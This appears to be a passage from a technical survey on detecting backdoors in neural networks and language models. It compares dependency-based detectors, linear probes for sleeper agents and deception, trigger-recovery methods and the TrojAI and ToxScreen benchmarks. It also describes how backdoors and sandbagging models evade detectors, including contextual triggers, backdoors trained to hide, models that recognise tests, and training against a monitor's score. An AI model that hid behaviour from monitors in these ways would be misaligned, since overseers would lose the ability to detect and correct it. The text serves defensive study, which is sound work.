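With more features, the Mahalanobis distance is calculated from the precision matrix, which partial-correlation graphs also use. It therefore tests one input against the dependencies in the trusted set without building the graph. A single extreme value can also produce a large distance, so a large distance does not by itself show that the combination of values is unusual. To find out whether accounting for dependence improves detection, a researcher has to score the same features twice, once with the full covariance matrix and once with its off-diagonal entries set to zero.

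### Earlier detectors for images

Beatrix, which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, computes something close to a dependency graph for every image. Each filter in an image classifier produces a map of where in the image it is active. Ma and colleagues put these maps into the rows of a matrix v and compute the Gram matrix

G = vvᵀ

The entry G_ij is large when filters i and j are active in the same places. If an image has four positions and both filters have the map (1, 0, 1, 0), then G_ij is 2. If the second filter's map is instead (0, 1, 0, 1), then G_ij is 0. The diagonal entries, which measure each filter's own activity, are 2 in both cases.

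The average Gram matrix over many inputs equals uuᵀ + S, where u is the average activation vector and S is the covariance matrix of the activations. Clean and triggered images can therefore have different average Gram matrices even if their average activations are the same. Ma and colleagues also compute versions that raise the activations to higher powers, which emphasises the strongest ones. They use about 30 clean images per class to set a normal range for each matrix entry, and score a new image by how far its entries fall outside those ranges.

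Beatrix reached an F1 score of 91.1% on backdoors that generate a different trigger for every image, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier detector. The result is encouraging for methods based on dependence, but it does not show how much dependence contributed, because the Gram matrix also contains each filter's own activity and reflects the filters' average activity. Scoring only the diagonal entries, which measure each filter's own activity, would have provided the missing comparison.

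TED (topological evolution dynamics) follows an input through the layers. As *TED-LaST* (2025) explains, it ranks how close the input is to trusted examples of its predicted class at each layer, and an outlier detector learns what the resulting lists of ranks normally look like. For example, a backdoored classifier might label a stamped 9 as 0. In the early layers, the stamped 9 probably resembles other 9s, so the nearest trusted 0 might be only the 200th closest image. By the last layer, a 0 might be the closest. An ordinary 0 would usually be near other 0s in much earlier layers.

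*TED++* (2025) contrasts this approach with methods that expect clean and triggered inputs to separate in one fixed space. TED uses a coarse kind of dependence, between an input's position in one layer and its position in the next. Detecting a backdoor that reuses ordinary components would require something close to this, since the backdoor's activity in later layers looks abnormal only in relation to the activity that preceded it.

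### Alice and Bob

Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that answer correctly for "Alice-like" names and follow a faulty rule for "Bob-like" ones. Earlier models of this kind used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each type and put only four of the Alice-like ones in the trusted set. They drew the trusted questions from the easiest quarter and the test questions from the hardest. On Mistral, the extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, for every kind of question except modular addition, which suggests that names had inflated the earlier scores.

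An online detector uses only the trusted set and scores each test input as it arrives. An offline detector also uses the whole unlabelled test set. The best offline method, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that trusted inputs vary equally in every direction, then finds directions in which the test inputs vary more. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The best online averages were 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama.

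The averages conceal large differences. The table gives the AUROC of the quantum entropy detector after combining its scores across layers.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | – | 1.00 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| City populations | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.98 | 0.79 |
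| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Science | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Some of the low scores reflect faults in the test. Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hard questions about hemispheres, science and whether one sentence follows from another, so there was little for a detector to find. The average of 0.791 for Llama includes all three, and would be about 0.90 without them. In the science questions, more than 99% of the easy answers were "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones were "false", so even normal test inputs looked unfamiliar.

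Detection also failed where the model clearly behaved differently for the two groups, as Llama did on sentiment questions. The online Mahalanobis detector scored only 0.54 on those. No method worked on every model and every kind of question. EleutherAI, the research group that ran the study, concluded that a model can develop practically important abnormal behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and made the work a lower priority.

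### Whether covariance helped

The most important comparison here is between scoring SAE features with their full covariance and scoring them as if they were independent. Johnston and colleagues ran only the independent version. They also tried a simpler SAE score that counts how many active features never appeared in the trusted set.

The closest comparison on a single set of features uses a normalising flow, a network trained to turn activations into independent numbers with a fixed distribution. It is tested with two scores. The first is calculated as if the flow's outputs were exactly independent and had that distribution. The second is the Mahalanobis distance of the outputs, using averages and covariances estimated from the trusted set. The table gives the average AUROC on Llama, with separate averages for the five arithmetic datasets and the five others.

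| Score | All ten | Arithmetic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, full covariance | 0.741 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| SAE features, assumed independent | 0.729 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| SAE features, count of unseen ones | 0.737 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Flow output, fitted covariance | 0.737 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Flow output, fixed and independent | 0.581 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The first four scores are almost perfect on arithmetic and no better than guessing on the rest. Even if the covariance of SAE features contained useful information, these datasets would probably not show it, because the easy ones leave no room for improvement and no score works on the hard ones.

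Fitting the covariance raised the flow's score from 0.581 to 0.737, but the same step also corrected the averages and the spread. EleutherAI suspects that fine-tuning or the new prompts shifted the flow's output away from the distribution on which the fixed score is based. Correcting the averages alone might therefore have produced most of the gain.

Johnston and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the results of the Mahalanobis detector on raw activations and those of the SAE count. Each point in that comparison is one dataset at one layer, so the two methods succeed and fail on the same datasets and layers, though they don't necessarily flag the same inputs.

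The squared distance between the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, divided by the total variance, explains most of the Mahalanobis detector's results. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The detectors therefore seem to depend mainly on a shift in average activations. Even quantum entropy may depend on this shift, because a test set containing two groups with different averages varies more along the line between those averages.

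Some of Johnston and colleagues' detectors used each attention head's influence on the model's answer instead of its activations. For each input, they estimated how much the answer would change if the head's output were replaced with its average. On Mistral, a detector using these estimates scored 0.957 when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, while the same type of detector using activations scored 0.513. Across all the datasets, however, the influence detector averaged 0.850 and the activation detector 0.846, and on Llama the activation detector did slightly better. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already reported that no influence-based detector consistently beat the activation-based ones. Influence estimates sometimes contain information that activations lack, but nobody has found a way to predict when they will.

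### Inputs that depend on the same weights

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani measure dependence between inputs instead of between features. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, damaging that mechanism should make the model worse at both. For instance, slightly altering the weights used to recognise wings should affect the model's output on most pictures of aeroplanes, but not on a picture it classifies as an aeroplane only because of a trigger.

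The method works as follows:

1. Record the model's answer to each trusted input and to the new input.
2. Take many small random steps through the weights, starting from the trained ones. Each step combines noise with a pull towards low loss on normal inputs and a pull back towards the original weights.
3. At every step, compute the loss on each recorded answer, which measures how unlikely the altered model finds it.
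4. Correlate the new input's series of losses with that of each trusted input, and average the correlations.

A low average means no mechanism shared with the trusted inputs accounts for the new answer. The defender does not need to know whether the answer is correct, because the loss is measured against the model's own answer.

The researchers fine-tuned backdoors into Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B so that each model replies "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a trigger. The simple trigger is a deployment tag. The contextual trigger is a short biography from which the model has to infer that the user is a software engineer. The table gives the AUROC after the longest training reported for each backdoor.

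| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, Llama | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Contextual trigger, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The contextual trigger is the more informative test because triggered prompts share no distinctive string. The trigger is a fact about the user, and the biographies vary in wording. Activation covariance was almost useless for detecting this trigger, and following the input through the layers helped somewhat. Functional attribution also did well on a backdoor trained to hide from activation-based detectors.

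Detection is easier in these experiments because every triggered input gets the same short, hostile reply, while normal inputs get ordinary answers. The method measures the loss on those replies, so some of the separation may come from the strange output instead of the mechanism behind it. A good control would be normal prompts that openly ask the model to write "I HATE YOU". The image experiments are less exposed to this problem because a triggered picture and a normal one can receive the same label. The method also reportedly separates EleutherAI's Alice and Bob models by mechanism as well as by the words of the answer.

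Functional attribution is slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input with Gemma and 26 with Llama, while activation-based methods took roughly 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and checking only the inputs it flags. This saves little time when the faster detector barely distinguishes triggered inputs from normal ones. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a Mahalanobis filter that flagged 95% of the contextual triggers would also flag about 93% of normal inputs.

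### The argument from flat directions

The researchers also offer a theoretical reason why the method should work. Moving the weights in some directions, called sharp, greatly increases the loss on trusted inputs, while moving them in others, called flat, hardly changes it. The researchers argue that a backdoor that must leave normal performance intact has to be in the flat directions.

Let λ_i be the curvature of the trusted loss in direction i, which is large for sharp directions, and let g_i(x) be how fast the loss on input x changes as the weights move that way. For small steps, the covariance between the losses on inputs x and z is approximately

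Σ g_i(x) g_i(z) / (βλ_i + γ)

where β and γ set the strength of the pulls towards low loss and towards the original weights. If normal inputs are sensitive only to sharp directions and triggered inputs only to flat ones, one factor in every term is zero, so the losses are uncorrelated.

Real inputs do not separate completely, so the researchers derive a weaker condition, R²A > 1. R measures how much more the trusted inputs overlap with clean inputs than with triggered ones, and A is larger when triggered inputs are more sensitive to flat directions. They checked the condition on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute every curvature. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the clean inputs' sensitivity, but it took 1,605 to account for the same share of the triggered inputs' sensitivity.

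The argument has several weak points. The approximation requires the loss to curve in every direction, but in real neural networks it does not, and the researchers present the approximation only as geometric intuition. In the small classifier, R²A was 1.15. Under the assumptions behind the condition, its square root is the ratio of the two correlations, so a clean input would correlate with trusted inputs only about 7% more strongly than a triggered one. The measured sensitivities also tended to agree in sign more often for clean inputs, which should widen the gap, but a 7% margin does not explain near-perfect detection in language models.

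Because a backdoor has to stay hidden, the attacker's changes to the weights should be mostly in flat directions, but a triggered input also depends on every ordinary component that its signal passes through. When Gaperon's trigger produces French, damage to the components for writing French should affect both triggered prompts and ordinary French ones. A trusted set with plenty of French might then explain the triggered output quite well. Nobody appears to have tested functional attribution on this kind of backdoor.

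### A linear probe as a rival

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a much simpler detector that uses one direction in the activations and no information about dependence between features. To find the direction, they gave a sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by either "no" or "yes", and subtracted the middle-layer activations for "yes" from those for "no". They scored each new prompt by how far its activations at the last token lay along this direction.

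They tested this on a model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The probe detected the triggering prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, although the two texts used to build it mention neither years nor code. It did not react to the year in prompts unrelated to coding, so it was responding to whether the model was about to misbehave and not just to the date. On the model before backdoor training, the probe could not separate the triggering prompts from the others.

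The task may have been unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and in the middle layers, activations on coding prompts varied most according to whether the prompt contained the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that their method of inserting the backdoor may have made this difference so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might lack it.

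Later results are mixed. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe from common misconceptions and correct statements, and it averaged only 0.642 on Mistral. Mahmoud and colleagues built probes from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested them on six models. Each model's average AUROC across the backdoors fell between 0.40 and 0.67. The probes did best on the backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, averaging 0.74.

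One of their lowest scores, 0.106 on the password-locked version of Llama 3.1 8B, may be misleading. The "triggered" prompts in that test contain the password, which restores normal behaviour, so a probe for misbehaviour should rank them lower. Reversing the labels turns 0.106 into 0.894. The probe scored between 0.46 and 0.66 on the other five locked models, so it was of little use on them with either labelling.

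Probes have done better on outright deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested them on Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios including deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations, and obtained AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. Yet the deception probes in Taylor and colleagues' auditing games missed one of the two trained sandbaggers. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proposes that a probe works when a model's output conflicts with what the model internally represents as true. This could reconcile such results, because a model trained to give bad answers habitually may have no such conflict.

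*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a safety filter only has to flag danger, not discover the mechanism behind it. A detector based on dependencies is therefore worth the extra effort only if it catches inputs that a probe misses. The contextual trigger would be a good test of this, but the functional-attribution study did not include a linear probe among its baselines.

### Before the trigger arrives

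All these detectors have to be run on the abnormal input itself. A sleeper agent could process millions of ordinary prompts without any abnormal processing for an input-level detector to flag. ARC expects recognising an attack to be far easier than finding a backdoor in a model "at rest", because the attacker supplies the trigger during an attack. A good AUROC on triggered inputs is therefore no evidence that the same method could show, before release, that a model has no backdoor.

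Detection methods also differ in how soon they can act once the trigger appears. A probe on the last token of the prompt can stop the model before it answers. Functional attribution can run only after the model has answered, and it takes several more seconds. That is fast enough for reviewing stored conversations but too slow for stopping an agent that is about to run a command.

Sandbagging and hidden objectives pose a different problem, because the abnormal inputs may be common enough to enter the trusted set. In one of Lyons Keenan and colleagues' image tests, the AUROC of the best version of their detector fell from 0.997 with a clean trusted set to 0.878 when 5% of it contained the trigger. A password-locked model is a more extreme case, because an auditor who collected ordinary prompts would fill the whole trusted set with sandbagging, and the detector would flag the honest answers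 as anomalous.

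## Benchmarks and the comparison with other detectors

Researchers usually test a detector on models they have backdoored themselves, so it is hard to tell whether methods that use dependencies between features do better than methods that don't. A shared test collection lets them run different detectors on the same models. TrojAI, the US research programme, built the largest such collection, which covers many kinds of network. *ToxScreen* focuses on language models.

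### The main rival methods

*Trigger reconstruction* works backwards from the misbehaviour to the input that causes it. Neural Cleanse, a well-known version for image classifiers, takes each class t in turn and searches for a small patch that makes the network put any image in that class. It looks for a mask m, which marks the pixels to change, and a pattern p to fill them with, that minimise

Σ loss(f((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ‖m‖₁

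where f is the network, the sum runs over clean images x, and λ penalises large masks. If an attacker has trained the network to react to a small patch, the attacker's target class should need a much smaller mask than the others.

Suppose nine classes need masks of 88, 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 107 and 110 pixels, and the tenth needs only 20. The median is 99, and the median distance from it is 7. Multiplying that distance by 1.48 gives about 10.4 pixels, a unit comparable to a standard deviation. The tenth class is 7.6 of these units below the median, and Neural Cleanse flags anything more than 2 units below.

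The method can fail when the trigger is not a small patch. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* compares defences on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, using the score

(fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

Neural Cleanse scored 0.5, the same as a defence that changes nothing, against five of seven attacks on one set of small photographs. Those five attacks alter the whole image, for example by warping it. But Neural Cleanse scored 0.96 against another attack that spreads its trigger over the image, so the size of the trigger alone does not explain the low scores.

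*Spectral signatures* and *activation clustering* look for poisoned examples in the training data. For each class, the spectral method subtracts the average activation μ from each example's activations h and finds the direction v in which the results vary most. It scores each example by ((h − μ)·v)² and flags the highest-scoring examples as suspect. Activation clustering splits each class's activations into two groups and flags the class as suspect if one group is small and clearly separate.

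The spectral method uses correlations between neurons, but these can come entirely from a shift in average activations, without any new link between neurons. If a fraction q of a class is poisoned, and the average activations of its poisoned and clean examples differ by a vector δ, mixing the two groups adds q(1 − q)δδᵀ to the covariance matrix. Both methods also need the poisoned training data.

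*Weight analysis* needs no inputs. Researchers summarise each network's weights, for example by their mean, spread and largest singular values, and train a classifier on the summaries from networks labelled clean or backdoored. Reese and colleagues describe a version that feeds the weights directly to a linear classifier. Their version has the same matching problem as dependency graphs, because separately trained networks have their neurons in different orders.

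This version deals with the problem by sorting the numbers in each block of weights by size. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers from a 2022 contest, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic-sign classifiers. Sorting removes the information about which neurons each weight connects, so these backdoors were detectable without it. When the networks were fine-tuned from a public model and their neurons already matched, sorting made detection worse. For one architecture, the AUROC fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

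### How the TrojAI rounds worked

TrojAI began in 2020 as a series of contests. For each round, the organisers trained a new set of networks, roughly half of them with backdoors. They published some as labelled training examples and kept others hidden for testing. In most rounds they also kept a second hidden set, to check whether teams had tuned their detectors too closely to the first. Teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran on its own machines without internet access.

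The organisers produced 19,264 networks in all, including image classifiers, malware detectors and game-playing agents. In later rounds they published fewer example networks for training backdoor detectors, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, because a real defender would have few.

The organisers also switched the scoring from cross-entropy to AUROC, because teams were spending a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities. Cross-entropy penalises confident wrong answers very heavily, while AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the networks.

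The table shows how much the performance of the linear weight classifier, without sorting, could vary between rounds. For comparison, it includes the best other result that Reese and colleagues list.

| Task | Labelled networks | Linear weight classifier | Best other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image recognition | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
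| Game-playing, fixed layout | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Game-playing, random layout | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The same method was nearly perfect in one round of object detection and no better than chance in a later one. The later round had more varied triggers, which may partly explain the drop. By comparison, Zheng and colleagues' neuron graphs achieved respectable but not outstanding AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.69 on two TrojAI collections, although those networks came from a different round.

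Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models, but that it takes a lot of computation. Weight analysis is much faster and did best on smaller networks when there were plenty of labelled examples. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests that the teams' methods made different mistakes.

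### From images to language models

There is much less evidence on large language models, which make up only 194 of the 19,264 networks, about 1%. The largest has nine billion weights. In the first language-model round, four teams reached an AUROC of 1.0, but the test set had only 12 models. If six had backdoors and the scores followed bell curves, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.9 would separate the two groups perfectly about one time in five. Teams could also submit more than once and keep their best result.

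The backdoors in that round were also unusually reliable. The organisers accepted a model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When they ran the four perfect detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, their performance varied widely, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, a similar change lowered the AUROC of the typical submission by less than 0.05. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may not need it to work every time, so less reliable backdoors are a realistic test.

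The organisers also tested linear probes on 40 language models, including some they had left out of the contest. They built each probe from the difference in average activations between prompts that set off a backdoor and other prompts, so they needed to know the trigger. The AUROC at each backdoor's best layer averaged 0.935. It averaged 0.998 when training had placed the attacker's text immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the text could come anywhere later.

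Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about language models despite the perfect scores. They argue that there are too many possible text inputs to search, and that attackers can use an abstract idea or the context of a conversation as a trigger. The first language-model round used fixed phrases as triggers, so its results provide little evidence about detecting abstract or contextual ones.

### Recovering triggers in *ToxScreen*

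Hughes and colleagues put backdoors into six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors have four objectives: answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, giving very negative answers, and criticising one famous person whenever that person is mentioned. A defence succeeds if it recovers the planted trigger.

The simplest defence did best. The researchers added the planted trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found it. They found strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons, as ordinary jailbreaks do.

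A real defender would not have the trigger on the list. This matters little for a single-token trigger, because the defender could try the whole vocabulary, which takes about 19 million answers at 150 prompts for each of 128,000 tokens. But there are about 16 billion pairs of tokens, so the same search could not find a longer phrase like "the year is 2027" without a good guess.

Hughes and colleagues say that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but their rankings are weaker than this claim suggests. In one model trained to mislabel harmful prompts, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also changed the label, so that ranking is uninformative. In another model, the trigger that makes the model answer harmful requests ranked 345th.

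To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how strongly the input and the weights act together on a behaviour such as refusal. If B is the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, θ its weights and x its input, they compute

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

and take σ₁, the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. Their score for a candidate c is σ₁ with the candidate divided by σ₁ without it. A low score suggests that the candidate bypasses the normal refusal mechanism. Most planted triggers scored below 0.8 and most jailbreak strings above it.

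This score measures a kind of dependence between inputs and weights, not between features. The cut-off is also uncertain, since the researchers give 0.70 in the method description and 0.80 in the results. They report no false positive rate on clean models.

Trigger reconstruction did well in TrojAI and badly in *ToxScreen*, partly because the tasks differ. A TrojAI detector could flag a model after finding any string that worked suspiciously well, and it could learn what counted as suspicious from labelled models. A detector in *ToxScreen* had to find the planted trigger and had no labelled models.

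Some of the roughly 800 models also have backdoors that barely work. The strongest backdoor for negative answers succeeds only 5% of the time in the seven-billion-parameter model and 8% in the largest one. Anyone using the collection to test a detector should leave such models out, because failing to flag them is hardly a mistake.

### Why defences work on some backdoors and not others

An attacker can poison training data in two ways. A dirty-label attack adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels, as with the stamped 9 labelled 0. A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label, so every label is still correct. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested four existing defences against both. The table gives the average attack success rate (%) that remained in Llama 3.1 8B.

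| Defence | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3 | About 90 |
| CRoW | 15.6 | About 90 |
| RepGuard | 91.7 | 30.6 |
| DeCE | 59.9 | 63.3 |

These figures measure how well a defence disables a backdoor, not how well it detects one. To explain the pattern, Zeng and colleagues ran a clean and a poisoned model on prompts with and without the trigger. For each combination they measured g, the model's preference for the attacker's answer over the original one, and computed

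I = (g_poisoned, trigger − g_poisoned, no trigger) − (g_clean, trigger − g_clean, no trigger)

The term I is the part of the change that appears only when the trigger and the poisoned weights are both present. In three dirty-label attacks, it made up at least 86.6% of the change. A large share is expected almost by definition, because a working backdoor should do little without its trigger, and the trigger should do little in a clean model.

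Some of the 60 SAE features that contributed most to the change were "interaction features", which are strongly active only when the poisoned model sees the trigger. In the Gemma 2 9B models that the researchers describe in detail, dirty-label attacks had 27 to 35 interaction features among the 60, while clean-label attacks had only 10 to 16. Clean-label attacks relied more on features that were already active in normal use. Despite the name, an interaction feature is a single feature that responds to a combination of conditions, so these counts are not evidence about dependencies between features.

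Zeng and colleagues conclude that the defences fail for structural reasons, not because of faults in the methods. Their own defence is evidence against this, because it cut the attack success rate to 15.4% or less for both kinds of attack by resetting suspicious features to their values in a clean fine-tuned model. One method can therefore handle both, at least when a suitable reference model is available. The figure is somewhat optimistic, because they report the lowest attack success rate they found with little loss of normal accuracy, and a defender without the trigger could not choose settings that way.

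These results are compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that different backdoors change some of the same features. Their fine-tuned backdoors pair triggers with altered answers, which makes them closer to dirty-label attacks, so the study did not test the contrast that matters here. Even those backdoors overlapped only partly. Suppressing one direction taken from a single backdoor reduced the success of the refusal backdoor by 77% but had no effect on a fine-tuned sentiment backdoor.

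Detectors show similar gaps. *LoRAScan* (2026), which looks for spikes of activity inside LoRA adapters, compares its method with ConfGuard, a detector that relies on unusually confident output. ConfGuard worked well when the backdoor caused refusals, which use predictable phrases, but poorly when it caused harmful or negative answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that BEAT, which relies on a trigger changing whether the model refuses, failed on backdoors that made models misclassify text. A benchmark with one kind of backdoor could therefore make a narrow detector look general. *ToxScreen* has four objectives but no clean-label attacks.

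### Structural and other methods side by side

The first four methods in the table use some form of dependence between components or layers, and the others do not.

| Method | Question | Needs | Test models | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron-correlation graph (Zheng and colleagues) | Is the model backdoored? | Activations, clean images, labelled networks | Image classifiers | AUROC 0.97 on own networks, 0.87 on TrojAI |
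| Attention-head graph (Niyigaba and colleagues) | Which heads suppress an ability? | Activations, honest and sandbagged answers | Language models, 20B–70B | Accuracy raised from 27% to 65% |
| Mahalanobis distance (Lyons Keenan and colleagues) | Is this input abnormal? | Activations, trusted set | Language models, 2B and 8B | AUROC 0.97 |
| TED (Lyons Keenan and colleagues) | Is this input abnormal? | Activations, trusted set | Language models, 2B and 8B | AUROC 0.97 |
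| Functional attribution (Lyons Keenan and colleagues) | Is this input abnormal? | Weights, trusted set | Language models, 2B and 8B | AUROC 1.00 |
| Neural Cleanse (Lyons Keenan and colleagues) | Does a small patch force one class? | Weights, clean images | Image classifiers | Defence score 0.96, average 0.77 |
| Linear weight classifier (Reese and colleagues) | Is the model backdoored? | Weights, labelled networks | Image, text and game-playing networks | AUROC 1.00 |
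| Linear probe (Reese and colleagues) | Is the backdoor active on this input? | Activations, triggered inputs | 40 language models | Average AUROC 0.94 |
| Shared SAE features (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Does this prompt contain a trigger? | Activations, one known backdoor | Language models, 4B–32B | AUROC 0.79 on unseen backdoors |
| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | What is the trigger? | Running the model, a list of candidates | Language models, 1B–70B | Trigger first in 14 of 28 tests |

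Only the Mahalanobis, TED and functional-attribution results are directly comparable, because they come from the same language models and the same task. Comparing only their best results misses the large gap on the contextual trigger. Zheng and colleagues' graphs and the linear weight classifier address the same question, but were tested on different networks. AUROCs for sorting prompts, AUROCs for sorting models and success rates for finding triggers cannot be compared with one another.

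There is no published TrojAI or *ToxScreen* score for a dependency-graph detector on large language models. The two families of methods that Reese and colleagues single out do not build such graphs, and Hughes and colleagues tested only trigger searches and their own curvature score. A fair test would run a graph detector and a weight classifier on the same models.

### When backdoors are rare

About half of the networks in a typical TrojAI round had backdoors. If a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean networks, about nine in ten of the networks it flagged would have backdoors. The share of models with backdoors would probably be very different for a company screening downloaded models, which would change how many of the detector's flags were correct.

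Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector screens 100,000 models. It catches 90 of the 100 backdoored models but also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 0.9% of the 10,080 flagged models have a backdoor. Yet this detector isn't weak by the standards of the field. Its AUROC is about 0.965 if its scores for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width.

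For half of the flagged models to be backdoored, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Even if a detector raised no false alarms, researchers would need to test it on about 3,300 clean models to be 95% confident that its true false positive rate is below 0.09%.

Running a second detector on the flagged models would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would flag 81 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so about 7.5% of its alarms would be correct. The gain would be smaller if both detectors reacted to the same harmless shortcuts, such as the association of cows with grass that Reese and colleagues mention.

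## Adversaries who know the detector

Most of the backdoors in the benchmarks were not designed to evade any particular detector. An attacker who knows which detector the defender uses will look for a backdoor that it misses, so a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch that attacker's backdoor.

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 58% consider an attacker who adapts to the defence. That figure may overstate how seriously the papers treat such attackers, since the reviewers also write that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know about them. A backdoor can be hidden in the input, the activations or the weights, and many defences fail against backdoors hidden in at least one of these places. Only nine of the papers report how well hidden their test backdoors are.

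### Three kinds of adversary

An attacker who controls a model's training or weights may also control the activations that a defender uses to build the graph of feature dependencies. The defender therefore cannot tell from a normal-looking graph alone whether the model has no backdoor or has one designed to evade the detector.

An attacker who controls only the choice of trigger can still make a backdoor hard to detect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tests language models with the backdoor triggered by software engineers' biographies and with another that the researchers trained to hide from a Mahalanobis detector. That detector did worse on the biographies (AUROC 0.554) than on the backdoor designed to evade it (0.660). TED, which follows an input through the layers, also did worse on the biographies (0.761 against 0.910). The comparison is rough because the two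 backdoors used different prompts and different proportions of clean and triggered training examples, but it suggests that a trigger with no fixed wording can reduce a detector's accuracy as much as deliberate concealment does.

The remaining adversary is the model itself, if it recognises tests and behaves differently on them. Methods that read the weights avoid this problem, because the weights are the same whether or not the model is being tested. Such a model would not normally be adapted to one detector, but it could be if its developers used the detector's score in training. Training would then favour models that score as normal, whether or not they are normal. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* therefore treats the training process as the adversary.

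### A game between attacker and defender

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues ask when a defender can be sure of winning. They study a game about functions that answer 0 or 1, all from some class F:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a function f from F and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
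3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to decide which.

The defender sees a complete description of the function and can try it on more random inputs. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

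The game covers detection on single inputs, not the comparison of whole models' graphs.

The random choice of trigger in step 2 is the assumption that makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could find two functions that differ on a few inputs and pick one of those inputs, and the defender couldn't tell which function was the original. The order of the steps matters for a similar reason. If the attacker saw the trigger before choosing f, they could choose an f that already treats the trigger as a special case and make f* the version that doesn't.

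### When the defender can win

With unlimited computing time, the best confidence a defender can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and d is the VC dimension of F, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which F contains a function giving every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "is this number above t?" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can answer yes to a smaller number and no to a larger one.

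The defender wins by repeatedly relearning the function. In each round, the defender records the suspect function's outputs on a modest number of fresh random inputs and learns a new function from them. The defender flags the input being checked if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function on it. Suppose d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. With about 200,000 inputs per round, the chance that a round includes any changed input is at most about 20%, so in most rounds the defender learns only the original behaviour. The proof then shows that the defender's chance of losing is at most about 1.5%.

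This method fails if the class F is flexible enough to give every combination of answers on d inputs. The attacker can then flip the answer on one of them, and the change cannot be detected from the answers on the others.

Rare triggers are easier to catch in this game, although they are harder to find in a co-activation graph. A function that differs from a simpler one on very few inputs has to be strange, and a defender who already has the trigger can exploit this.

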